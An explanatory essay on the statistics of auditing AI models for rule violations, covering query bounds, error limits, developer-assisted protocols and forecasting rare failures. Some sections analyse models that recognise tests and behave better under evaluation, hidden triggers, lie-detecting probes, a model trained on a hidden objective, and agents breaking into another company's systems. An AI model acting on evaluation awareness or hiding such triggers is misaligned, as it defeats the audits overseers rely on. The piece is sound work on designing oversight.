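An auditor who follows a fixed procedure and must never make a mistake has to query all N inputs on a list before accepting a model, because the last input may still produce a violation after N − 1 acceptable answers. Feng and Stiller (2026) prove this in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

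Accepting a small chance of error barely reduces the number of queries needed if only one input on the list is bad. With 4,096 inputs, an auditor has to check 3,892 at random to have a 95% chance of finding the bad one. An auditor who checks 256 random inputs and finds no violation can say with 95% confidence only that at most 46 of the 4,096 are bad.

Feng and Stiller tested this in their preprint. They trained made-up secrets into two open models, then trained the models to refuse requests for them. For each of 48 combinations of secret and model version, they ran all 4,096 prompts on a list. In 30 of these combinations, at least one prompt produced the secret. An auditor who picked 256 prompts at random for each of the 30 would find no leak in about 41% of them. Most of these misses would come from 13 combinations in which at most seven prompts produced the secret.

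Feng and Stiller also tried an adaptive rule that favoured prompts resembling those that had already leaked. It found about 28% of the leaking prompts with 256 queries, compared with 6% for random choice. But it missed every leak in about 43% of combinations, roughly the same share as random choice, because it had no leaks to compare prompts with until it found the first one.

Even a complete check covers only the conditions it was run under. Feng and Stiller ran the prompts both one at a time and in batches of eight, and 342 of the 2,658 leaks they found appeared under only one of the two conditions. One of the 48 combinations leaked only when the prompts were batched.

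An auditor cannot check every input to an ordinary chatbot. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² different 20-token prompts. If the model also samples its answers at random, an auditor cannot fully check even one prompt, because the model might break the rule once in a trillion answers, and no finite number of acceptable answers proves that it never will. A rule that requires a violation rate of exactly zero therefore lacks the indifference zone that a finite audit needs.

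### What happens when the model recognises the test?

An auditor can test the right topics and still get the wrong answer if the model behaves better in tests than in use. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates how this affects false accepts. In the preprint's example, a system is allowed to fail on at most 5% of tasks. The auditor runs 400 tests and certifies the system if it fails at most 11 of them, which keeps the chance of a false accept below 2.5% if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

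deVadoss assumes that the system recognises some share of the tests and fails 60% less often on those. A system that fails 6% of the time in use and recognises every test then fails only 2.4% of the tests. The table shows how often systems above the limit pass.

| True failure rate | Recognises no tests | Recognises half | Recognises three quarters | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 74.3% |
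| 8% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 37.1% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 12.2% |

These are exact calculations for an imagined system, and deVadoss tested no language model. The 60% reduction is an assumption.

More tests make a false accept more likely when a system recognises enough of them to bring its observed failure rate below the limit. A system that fails 6% of tasks in use and recognises half the tests has an observed failure rate of 4.2%, just below the limit. By the normal approximation, increasing the number of tests from 400 to 4,000 raises its chance of passing from 8.7% to about 64%. If it recognises every test, it passes almost every time. Additional tests give the auditor a more precise estimate of the failure rate under test, which is lower than the failure rate in use.

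An imperfect grader causes a similar problem, since one with a 40% hit rate also reveals only 40% of failures. If the auditor knows the hit rate, they can lower the limit from 5% to 2% and run more queries to make up for the weaker signal. They can measure a grader's hit rate on known violations, but to measure how much a model reduces its failures in tests, they would have to know how it behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. If the reduction could be anything up to 100%, a non-compliant model may produce no failures in testing, and its transcripts can match those of a model that never fails.

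If the auditor instead grades a random sample of real traffic and the system cannot tell which tasks are in the sample, recognising tests no longer helps it pass. In deVadoss's example, the system with a 6% failure rate then passes 0.2% of the time. This method requires someone independent to grade the outcomes afterwards, and it exposes users to the failures that the audit is meant to detect.

### How often do models recognise tests?

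Measurements from 2026 of how well models recognize evaluations vary widely depending on what they count. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Four open models gave the evaluation transcript a higher score than the real-use one about 78% to 81% of the time. For some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave an average probability above 83% that a transcript was from an evaluation.

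For scores to separate the two groups 78% of the time, the groups must be at least 0.34 apart in total variation distance. If a model could tell tests from use this well during a conversation, the earlier bound would allow its violation rates to differ by 34 percentage points between tests and use. But these models were asked to judge transcripts. A model in the middle of a task may not consider whether it is being tested, and may behave the same way even if it does.

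According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), AI developers' system cards for frontier models typically report the share of reasoning traces in which the model states that it is being tested, as judged by another language model. The preprint cautions that these rates may be unreliable because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model frequently said it was being tested, so the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

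In other settings, the rates are low. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports stated awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. If models recognised 5% of tests, the false-accept rate in deVadoss's main example would rise only from 0.2% to about 0.3%. But models may recognise tests without saying so, so the recognition rate could be higher than 5%.

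The effect of recognising a test on behaviour is also uncertain. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and got higher safety scores. These are correlations, but the preprint also cites an experiment in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested from the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. To correct a failure rate, an auditor would need to know both the share of tests recognised and the change in behaviour, and these figures don't include both for any one model.

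### Are these worst cases realistic?

The impossibility results concern models chosen to defeat the audit, and most real models may be nothing like them. Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. An auditor who has good reason to rule out such models can use the ordinary bounds. But that reason must come from outside the transcript, which is the same with or without a twin.

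A passed audit still puts an upper bound on the violation rate for the distribution it sampled. After 2,995 random queries without a violation, the auditor can be 95% confident that this rate is below 0.1%. If 98% of real use follows the same distribution and the model behaves the same in tests and in use, the overall rate is below about 2.1%, even if the model always breaks the rule in the remaining 2%. More queries from the same distribution without a violation would lower the 0.1% bound but not the 2%.

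The same limit appears if the auditor assigns probabilities before testing. Suppose 90% of submitted models never break the rule, 9% break it in 1% of queries, and 1% break it in use but never in testing. After 299 queries without a violation, the probability that a model is non-compliant falls from 10% to about 1.6%. No number of queries can bring it below about 1.1%. The audit is very informative about failures that can appear in testing, but the final figure depends almost entirely on the auditor's initial assumption that 1% of models break the rule only in use.

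## Can more access, the developer's help or extra assumptions reduce the evidence needed?

When more queries of the same kind no longer help, the auditor can still change the inputs to the lower bound on the evidence needed. Access to the model's internals can raise the KL divergence per query, because the auditor observes more each time. The developer can run most of the evaluations while the auditor checks a few of them. An extra assumption can rule out the non-compliant models that are hardest to detect, but the verdict then depends on that assumption being true.

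### What extra access adds to a query

More access can never lower the divergence, by the data-processing inequality, but it doesn't always raise it. Suppose the 1% chatbot has a 1% chance of giving forbidden advice in every conversation, whatever the customer asks, and the 2% chatbot has a 2% chance. An auditor who can read this probability from the model needs one query, compared with 1,567 in the best fixed-size plan. Now suppose instead that each chatbot always gives forbidden advice on certain prompts, which make up 1% or 2% of the total, and never on the rest. Every probability is then 0 or 1, so reading it adds no information beyond the output, and the auditor still needs 1,567 prompts.

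Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, for reasons beyond the number of queries. An auditor with the weights, unlike one who sees only outputs, can compute which changes to an input make harmful output more likely, or train the model further to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden.

The preprint *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment that also suggests that more access helps. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through its interface, and failed. This is weak evidence, because if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that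 it would be the team without access. The experiment also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

### Access, data and compute compared

Goyal and colleagues measure how much each resource contributes. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit task, and vary three things: how much of the audited model the probe sees, how many queries it gets and how many parameters it has. Access starts with the output alone, then adds the model's scores or probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. They tried this on three tasks:

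- **Fairness:** the probe estimates the demographic parity gap of a small classifier from 4 to 100 queries. The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers with different gaps for this.
- **Manipulation:** the probe decides whether the developer has reported the classifier's real answer to a query or its answer to a different input. The researchers chose the other input so that the prediction flips but looks about equally confident.
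- **Lies:** the probe decides whether a language model's reply is a lie. The four models had 24 to 72 billion parameters, and a system prompt had told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive.

The table shows the approximate improvement from increasing each resource. For fairness, improvement is the reduction in the average error of the estimated gap. For the other tasks, it is the increase in AUROC, how often the probe scores a manipulated answer or a lie above an honest one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

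| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulation | about 0.19 | helps up to about 100 queries per classifier | rarely helps |
| Lies | 0.13 from the first visible hidden layer, at most 0.01 from each further one | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | at most 0.035 |

In a fairness audit, extra data helps more than extra access because the auditor can already calculate the gap from the model's outputs, and the main obstacle is sampling error.

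For manipulation, by contrast, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when the probe had only the reported prediction, however much data or compute it had. An auditor can learn nothing from a yes or no about which input produced it without already knowing how that classifier behaves. The classifier's internal values depend on the input, and the hidden layer closest to the input added another 0.05.

In lie detection, more data partly made up for missing access. Without access to hidden layers, 3,000 labelled transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. Access to one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98.

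These transcripts are training examples with known answers, so we can't directly infer from their number how many queries an audit needs. We can estimate that by treating the probe as an imperfect grader. Suppose the auditor must distinguish a model that lies in 1% of its replies from one that lies in 2%, and sets the probe to flag 5% of honest replies. If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 57% of lies, and one with 0.98 catches about 90%. For audit error rates of 5%, the data-processing bound is about 11,000 replies with the weaker probe and 4,400 with the stronger one, compared with 850 for a perfect grader.

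A probe can also fail badly on lies unlike those it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested their probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to 0.5. More training data usually made this worse for probes that used hidden layers, perhaps because they learned to detect the instruction to deceive.

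At an AUROC of 0.67, the same calculation gives a hit rate of only about 15% and a lower bound of about 240,000 replies. An auditor who still believed the hit rate was 90% would falsely accept the model that lies 2% of the time, because the probe would flag about 5.2% of its replies, fewer than the 5.9% the auditor expects from a compliant model.

The experiments have other limits. The contour plots show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates what an auditor could expect from a single run. The researchers also trained the fairness probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they knew, and a real auditor rarely has comparable data. However, a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

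In practice, investigators can also have extensive access of one kind and none of another. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Three researchers worked on seven pre-agreed questions for six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the main model involved.

### Internal probes do not make estimation cheap

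Seeing inside a model is most attractive when a trigger is too rare in testing for the auditor to find. Srivastava considers a probe that reads the model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is present. Its quality γ is its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, the same quantity as t − f for a grader. According to the preprint, an auditor can estimate the model's average loss in use to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, from

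(18/(γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

samples. For a probe with γ = 0.8 and with ε_R and η both at 5%, that is about 62,000 samples from real use, plus as many from the test distribution.

However, the proof contains a mistake, so this number may not be enough. Suppose the probe has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the trigger is present in 10% of use, and the model breaks the rule exactly when the trigger is present. The true average loss is then 0.1, but the estimator in the proof approaches 0.012 as the auditor collects more samples. Its error therefore approaches 0.088, which is more than the permitted 0.05.

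The theorem also assumes the auditor has samples from real use, which the black-box auditor in Srivastava's lower bounds does not have. With those samples, the auditor may not need a probe, because if someone can grade what the model does on them, averaging the losses over 738 samples gives the same precision by Hoeffding's inequality. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the samples. If they come from an approximation of real use at total variation distance τ, the estimate can be off by up to a further τ, and a larger sample will not correct this error.

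A probe could still be useful if it revealed a trigger mechanism without any input that activates it. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and an auditor would have to know how often the probe detects triggers that nobody has seen.

### Letting the developer do most of the work

A developer's help can save effort for an auditor with no access to internals, even if the developer may cheat. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026, preprint) studies audits in which the developer claims a certain rate and helps the auditor verify it. The auditor should accept if the true rate is within a small distance of the claim and reject if it is beyond a larger distance. The gap g between these two distances serves as the indifference zone.

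Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 80% of customers' questions correctly. The auditor wants to accept if the true rate is within 1 percentage point of this and reject if it is more than 3 points away, so g is 2 points. With both error limits at 5%, a simple version of the protocol works like this:

1. The auditor collects 87,641 random customer questions and sends them to the developer.
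2. The developer runs the model on all of them, grades the answers and returns every grade.
3. The auditor rejects if the reported average is more than 2 points from 80%.
4. The auditor picks 736 of the questions at random, runs and grades them independently, and rejects if any grade differs from the developer's.

In a sample this large, the share of correct answers is within half a percentage point of the true rate at least 97.5% of the time. When it is, and the true rate is more than 3 points from the claim, the developer can pass step 3 only by shifting the average by more than half a point, which requires falsifying more than one grade in 200. The developer has to send the grades before learning which ones the auditor will check, and 736 random checks miss that much falsification at most 2.5% of the time. By the same inequality, an auditor working alone would need to evaluate about 18,400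 answers.

In general, the developer performs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor on the order of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially lower for rates well away from 0% and 100%. The auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations because a cheating developer only has to hide failures on a share of inputs proportional to g, and the auditor can catch this only by evaluating one of those inputs. The two parties together need on the order of 1/g² because a lone auditor would need that many and could play both roles.

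The preprint's more elaborate protocols need about the same number of evaluations but less communication. None can reduce false rejects to exactly zero for such rates unless the two parties together evaluate a fixed share of all possible inputs.

### Who supplies the test questions?

In the example, the auditor saves evaluations but still has to collect all 87,641 questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the questions come from real customers, the auditor must collect on the order of 1/g² of them, whatever the developer does. A dishonest developer can send exactly the messages that an honest one would send if the claim were true, so only the auditor's own sample can show that the claim is false. Applying the data-processing bound to this argument gives a minimum of about 2,300 questions in the example.

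This work falls to the order of 1/g if a public program generates the questions from random numbers that both parties can choose. The auditor then sends a short seed instead of a long list and generates only the questions to be checked. The parties can also take the seed from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model and the auditors have fixed their criteria. The developer evaluates the resulting test set once, and any number of auditors can then check the claims, each using on the order of 1/g evaluations.

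The resulting certificate applies to generated questions, and the protocol doesn't measure how far their distribution is from that of real questions. If the total variation distance between the two is 0.03, a model that gets 80% of generated questions right could get only 77% of real questions right.

### When the developer's help is worth less

For the most serious violations, the developer's help may barely reduce the evidence needed. Couteau and colleagues note that if the claimed rate is zero and the auditor tolerates no violations, an auditor working alone needs only on the order of 1/g queries, as with a zero-failure record. The auditor can check a developer's report of no violations only by looking for violations.

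Disagreement about grades is a more common problem. In the simple protocol, an honest developer whose grades differ from the auditor's on 0.5% of answers would pass step 4 only about 2.5% of the time. Couteau and colleagues give a protocol that tolerates disagreement, but its cost depends on

g − 2κ,

where κ is the average disagreement between the two graders. With g at 2 points and κ at 0.5 points, the number of evaluations grows by a factor of about four for both parties. If they disagree on 1% of answers, the guarantee disappears. Human graders often disagree more than that about what counts as harmful, so an audit of harmful outputs would need a much wider gap or very precise instructions.

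The protocol also assumes that the model stays the same throughout, so the proof doesn't cover a developer who can change it after seeing the questions. Nor does the protocol show that customers later get the model that passed. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer and the auditor will agree on misleading grades.

### Certifying many settings at once

A regulator may want a model to meet a standard in every country or for every group of users, not just on average. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show that estimating the failure rate in each of m settings to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² queries in the worst case.

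The proof uses m settings with no inputs in common. Each setting's failure rate is slightly above or slightly below 50%, independently of the others. Queries in one setting therefore give no information about the others, and at least one setting gets no more than 1/m of the queries. Finding only the worst setting takes as many queries, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which one it is.

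The auditor needs fewer queries if the settings overlap. Suppose users in 50 countries ask the same kinds of questions in different proportions, and no question is more than twice as common in any country as in the pooled traffic. The auditor can draw one sample from the pooled traffic and reuse it for every country, weighting each question by its frequency in that country divided by its pooled frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, 6,081 queries are enough to estimate all 50 failure rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Sampling each country separately would take 76,050 queries.

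Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity V. It comes from the single sampling distribution that covers all the settings best, and is the largest average squared deviation of the weights from 1 in any setting. With δ as the permitted probability of error, the number of queries is at most on the order of

(1 + V) × ln(m/δ)/ε².

In the example, V is at most 1. For settings with nothing in common, V is m − 1, and the saving disappears.

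To compute the weights, the auditor has to know how common each question is in each country. Suppose the model fails on half of all medical questions, and these make up 20% of one country's traffic. If the auditor believes they make up only 2%, the auditor will estimate that they add 1 percentage point to that country's failure rate, when they actually add 10.

Wu and colleagues show that assuming a model is simple, in the sense of having limited size, is not enough to save queries. They consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of elementary logical operations, with n-bit inputs and a bounded number of parts. To tell a flawless circuit from one that fails on M inputs, where M depends on the size limit, an auditor needs at least on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries, which can exceed the number of bits needed to describe the circuit. To reduce the number of queries, an assumption therefore has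 to connect the model's behaviour on tested inputs with its behaviour on untested ones.

### Proving part of the answer

For ordinary software, a mathematical proof can sometimes make that connection. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proofs about some inputs with random tests of the rest. Its example is a safety monitor that takes one whole number as input. An automated solver proves that every input below 50 follows a safe path through the code. Those inputs make up about 99.43% of use and need no testing. The condition that causes failures among larger inputs is too complicated for the solver, so the method tests a random sample of them.

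To show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 random tests from normal use without a failure. After the proof, the auditor only has to show that fewer than about 17.5% of inputs of 50 or more fail, which takes 16 tests without a failure. Ray and Thakkar report that, on programs where failures are rare and concentrated in a few regions, their tool needs up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision.

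The saving depends on knowing how often each input occurs. If inputs of 50 or more actually make up 20% of use, the same 16 results put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3.4% instead of 0.1%. The tool also requires the program's code, and the program must have a finite set of whole-number inputs and always give the same output for the same input. The tool's exact calculation of each region's share of use assumes that the inputs vary independently.

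These conditions don't fit a large language model, and nobody can currently prove that one is safe on 99% of prompts. The method could apply to conventional code around a model. For example, if a filter passes only 1% of requests to the model and gives the rest a fixed answer, a proof about the filter covers the other 99% however the model behaves. The auditor then only has to test the requests that reach the model.

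### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

Where no proof is possible, an auditor can assume that rare failures follow the same pattern as more common ones, as Jones and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing a violation instead of counting violations, because a prompt that produced none may still have had some chance of producing one. They find that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of prompts, and they extrapolate from the largest probabilities in a small sample to those in a much larger one.

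As a simplified example, suppose the highest violation probability (p) among 1,000 prompts is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The value of −ln p is 13.8 for the tenth highest and 9.2 for the highest, so it falls by a factor of 1.5 from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%. If −ln p for the highest probability keeps falling by that factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the highest violation probability would be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. A test with one answer to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no violations.

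In experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method supports a much stronger conclusion than a zero-failure record does because it assumes a smooth relationship between the sampled prompts and worse ones outside the sample.

A trigger breaks that relationship. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always produces a violation and the other prompts follow the pattern above. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses the trigger 99% of the time, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 1.7%. The actual chance that those 100,000 prompts include at least one trigger is 63%. The auditor can check a forecast by testing ten times as many prompts, but this tests the pattern only up to that sample size.

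The method is also hard to use with outputs alone. If a prompt produces a violation once in a million answers, the auditor needs about three million answers to that one prompt for a 95% chance of seeing one. An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific forbidden text without waiting for the model to produce it.

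## How should an audit be designed to control both errors?

The bounds are most useful before an audit starts, while the auditor can still change the claim, the error limits or the budget. An auditor can plan in this order:

1. State the claim, the version of the system it covers and the source of the queries.
2. Set p0, p1, α and β from the cost of each error.
3. Compute the lower bound and compare it with the budget.
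4. Choose a test and calculate how many queries are enough for it.
5. Write down the rules before the first query, including when the verdict will be "unresolved".
6. Run the audit and publish these choices with the verdict.

Suppose a health insurer's chatbot must not tell customers to stop taking prescribed medicine. The regulator treats a violation rate of 0.1% as compliant and 0.5% as non-compliant, and allows a false-reject rate of 10% and a false-accept rate of 1%.

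### Stating the claim

An audit can't measure a violation rate for a claim as vague as "the chatbot is safe". deVadoss proposes that a claim specify a frozen configuration (the model version, prompts, tools and memory), the mix of situations it covers, the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence level and an expiry date. If the insurer changes the system prompt, the old claim no longer applies.

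Someone also has to decide what mix of conversations the audit should test. The insurer knows its customers best, but it gains from making their requests look easier than they are. In deVadoss's simulations, an auditor ran 400 tasks on each system, drawn from a mix that the developer declared. Systems whose true failure rate was above the 5% limit had a 0.2% chance of certification when the declared mix was honest, and a 45.7% chance when developers could shift it towards easy tasks without penalty. deVadoss suggests penalising developers according to how far the declared mix differs from later traffic. When the weight on this penalty was ten times the value of a certificate, the chance of a wrong certificate fell back to about 0.2%. The regulator needs access to traffic records to apply the penalty. Testing on a random sample of real conversations removes the need for a declared mix, and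 it also prevents the chatbot from recognising the test.

An overall failure rate can hide a small group of users for whom the system works badly. Suppose a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else. deVadoss calculates that it passes the 400-task audit 85% of the time, although its failure rate for that small group is three times the limit. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of certifying a group with a 2% failure rate needs 312 tasks from that group. If the auditor can't draw tasks directly from the group, a representative sample of all users would need about 31,200 tasks to include that many.

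### Setting the rates and the error limits

The non-compliant rate p1 should be based on the harm it would cause. If the chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.5% means it tells 500 customers a month to stop their medicine. The compliant rate p0 should be one that a careful developer can reach, because the audit will reject up to 10% of models at exactly that rate. At 0.1%, the chatbot would still give 100 such answers a month. A regulator who finds that intolerable has to lower both rates and run more queries.

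The error limits depend on how harmful each error is. Suppose the regulator considers a false accept ten times as harmful as a false reject, and thinks a submitted model is equally likely to be at 0.1% or 0.5%. If the false reject limit α is 10% and the false accept limit β is 1%, the two errors contribute equally to the expected loss.

### From the lower bound to a working plan

The data-processing bound for false accepts gives

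n ≥ d(0.9‖0.01) / KL(P0‖P1) = 3.821 / 0.002399 ≈ 1,593.

A fixed-size audit needs at least 1,593 queries to meet both limits, because the bound for false accepts is higher than the bound of 549 for false rejects. An auditor who can't run that many queries should change the plan before continuing.

To find a plan that works, the auditor chooses how many violations to allow, then finds the smallest number of queries that keeps false accepts at 1%. Each row of the table shows the result for a different number of allowed violations.

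| Violations allowed | Queries needed for 1% false accepts | False rejects at a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 919 | 60% |
| 1 | about 1,330 | 38% |
| 2 | about 1,680 | 24% |
| 3 | about 2,010 | 14% |
| 4 | 2,318 | 8.6% |

Only the last plan meets both limits. It needs 2,321 queries by the Poisson approximation and 2,318 by the exact binomial calculation. The normal approximation gives about 2,620 because it is inaccurate when the auditor expects only a few violations.

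Both plans accept 1% of models at the non-compliant rate, although the zero-tolerance plan looks stricter. It also costs less than half as much, but the other plan's extra 1,399 queries make it less likely to reject compliant models. If each query costs £2 to run and grade, the extra queries cost about £2,800 and cut the chance of rejecting a model at 0.1% by 51 percentage points. For such a model, they are worth the money if a wrongful rejection costs more than about £5,400.

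We can also check the cutoff against how bad each error is. With 2,318 queries and the two rates equally likely beforehand, allowing four violations gives the lowest expected loss if a false accept is between about 3.4 and 17 times as bad as a false reject. The regulator's factor of ten is well inside that range.

Developers should see the chance of passing at other rates too. A model with a 0.05% violation rate passes 99% of the time. In the indifference zone, a model passes 51% of the time at a rate of 0.2% and 18% of the time at 0.3%. A developer who wants to be nearly sure of passing therefore has to aim for about 0.05%.

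The auditor can save queries by rejecting as soon as the fifth violation appears. This leaves both error rates unchanged, and a model with a 0.5% violation rate takes about 1,000 queries on average. Wald's sequential test also saves queries on compliant models. If the auditor rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 10 and accepts when it falls to 1/100, a model with a 0.1% violation rate takes between 1,593 and about 1,920 queries on average. Some audits will take more than 2,318 queries, so the auditor needs money in reserve.

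All these numbers assume a perfect grader and independent queries, so the auditor has to adjust them for grading errors and related prompts.

### What to do with a budget of 500

Suppose the regulator can pay for only 500 queries. If the auditor keeps false rejects at 10%, even the best possible test accepts 28% of models with a 0.5% failure rate. If the auditor instead accepts only models with no failures in the 500 queries, the audit still accepts 8.2% of models with a 0.5% failure rate and rejects 39% of models with a 0.1% failure rate.

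An auditor can keep both error rates within their limits by allowing a third verdict, "unresolved". With 500 queries, the auditor can never accept, because a model with a 0.5% violation rate produces no violations 8.2% of the time, which exceeds the 1% limit on false accepts. The auditor can still reject after two or more violations, because a model with a 0.1% violation rate produces that many only 9.0% of the time, which is within the limit on false rejects.

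| Verdict after 500 queries | Model at 0.1% | Model at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0% | 0% |
| Unresolved (no violations or one) | 91.0% | 28.7% |
| Reject (two or more) | 9.0% | 71.3% |

So a small audit can catch many bad models, but it can't confirm that a model is good. After 500 queries without a violation, the auditor can still report with 99% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.92%, but that doesn't rule out a rate of 0.5%.

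The regulator should decide in advance whether the insurer may launch the chatbot after an unresolved verdict. Otherwise, the auditor will feel pressure to turn "unresolved" into whichever verdict is convenient. If the insurer may launch unless the auditor rejects the chatbot, 28.7% of models at 0.5% reach customers, whereas requiring an acceptance keeps out every model, however good.

An auditor may get money for more queries after an audit begins. If the auditor rejects models with two violations after 500 queries, then extends the audit to 2,318 queries for the rest, the false-reject rate rises to about 15%, because compliant models have two chances to fail. The auditor can avoid this with a staged plan that rejects a model after 500 queries only if it has at least three violations, and otherwise continues to 2,318 queries and allows four violations in total. False rejects are then about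 9%, and false accepts stay below 1%. The first stage alone rejects 46% of models with a 0.5% violation rate. If the money doesn't arrive, the audit of any model not rejected in the first stage ends as unresolved.

### Fixing the rules in advance

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, a preprint by Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes a protocol that works this way. It tests whether an AI research agent's result depended on the experiments it ran. Fresh agents get the same starting information, but not the experimental results, and try to match the score. Before the original run, the auditor registers the task, model, budget, scoring, stopping rule and statistical analysis.

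The protocol allows the verdicts "pass", "refuted" and "inconclusive", plus "not evaluated" for tests that nobody ran. An inconclusive verdict must be labelled with its reason, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. The distinction is useful because more queries may resolve statistical uncertainty, but they won't repair missing records. In two of the audits, a test of whether feedback helped the agent was inconclusive, once for each reason. In the incomplete audit, 59 of 60 planned pairs of control runs were available for analysis.

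In the main test, none of 96 fresh agents matched the score in either audit. Ning and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of error, so the upper limit on the success rate was 4.68%, just under their 5% threshold. Ninety attempts without a match would have been enough to meet it. Ning and colleagues ran and checked these audits themselves, so the results illustrate how the protocol works but aren't independent certificates.

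Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed error allowance, even if nobody finishes it. Without this rule, a developer could cancel any audit that was going badly and start again. Cancelled audits would disappear from the record, and the published false-accept rate would be lower than the true rate.

### When a provider can try again

The same problem arises openly if a rejected provider may resubmit. A model at 0.5% passes the 2,318-query plan about 1% of the time. If the provider resubmits it unchanged and the auditor draws fresh queries each time, the model has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts and a 50% chance in about 70. A model at 0.3%, which is within the indifference zone, has a 62% chance of passing within five attempts.

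The auditor can plan for a second attempt, since banning resubmission would be unfair to compliant models that failed by chance. With about 1,850 queries per attempt and at most two violations allowed, a model with a 0.5% violation rate passes each attempt 0.5% of the time, so its total chance of passing stays within 1%. A model with a 0.1% violation rate fails each attempt 28% of the time, but fails both only about 8% of the time. Auditing it takes about 2,400 queries on average, hardly more than the single audit. This works only if the developer can't train the model on the questions from the first attempt.

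For longer series, deVadoss compares three ways to set the false-accept limit:

- **Halving:** each audit gets half the limit of the one before, so the limits never add up to more than 5%.
- **Fixed reset:** every audit gets the full 5%.
- **α-investing:** the auditor has an error allowance, spends some of it on each audit and earns some back with each certificate. This limits roughly the share of certificates that go to unacceptable systems, not the chance of ever making a mistake. (The α in the name refers to what we call β.)

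In the simulation, a deployment goes through 24 audits of 400 tasks each. The system is acceptable 70% of the time, with a 2% failure rate. Otherwise it fails at exactly the 5% limit, where false accepts are most likely. These are the results over 5,000 simulated series:

| Schedule | At least one false accept in 24 audits | Approximate share of false certificates | Acceptable systems certified |
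|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23% | 1.6% | 94% |
| α-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% |

When the unacceptable systems failed 8% of the time instead, false accepts almost disappeared under all three schedules, and the share of acceptable systems certified under each barely changed.

deVadoss prefers α-investing to a fixed reset because it comes with a guarantee. In this simulation, however, the fixed reset did better on all three measures. The guarantee matters when most submissions are bad. If all 24 systems were at the 5% limit, a fixed reset would falsely accept at least one of them 58% of the time, whereas α-investing would keep the expected number of false accepts at or below 0.05.

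Halving does badly mainly because every audit has only 400 tasks. After about fifteen audits, the limit is so strict that almost no system can pass. An auditor can avoid this by making later audits larger. In the chatbot example, each halving of β adds only about 260 queries to the lower bound, so the 24th audit would have a lower bound of about 7,800 queries, roughly five times the original 1,593. For serious harms, I think halving with larger audits is better than either of the other schedules because it limits the chance of ever accepting a non-compliant model.

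### Several claims at once

An audit may also cover several claims about one system, such as one for each of five kinds of dangerous advice. How to divide the error limits among the claims depends on what the verdict means.

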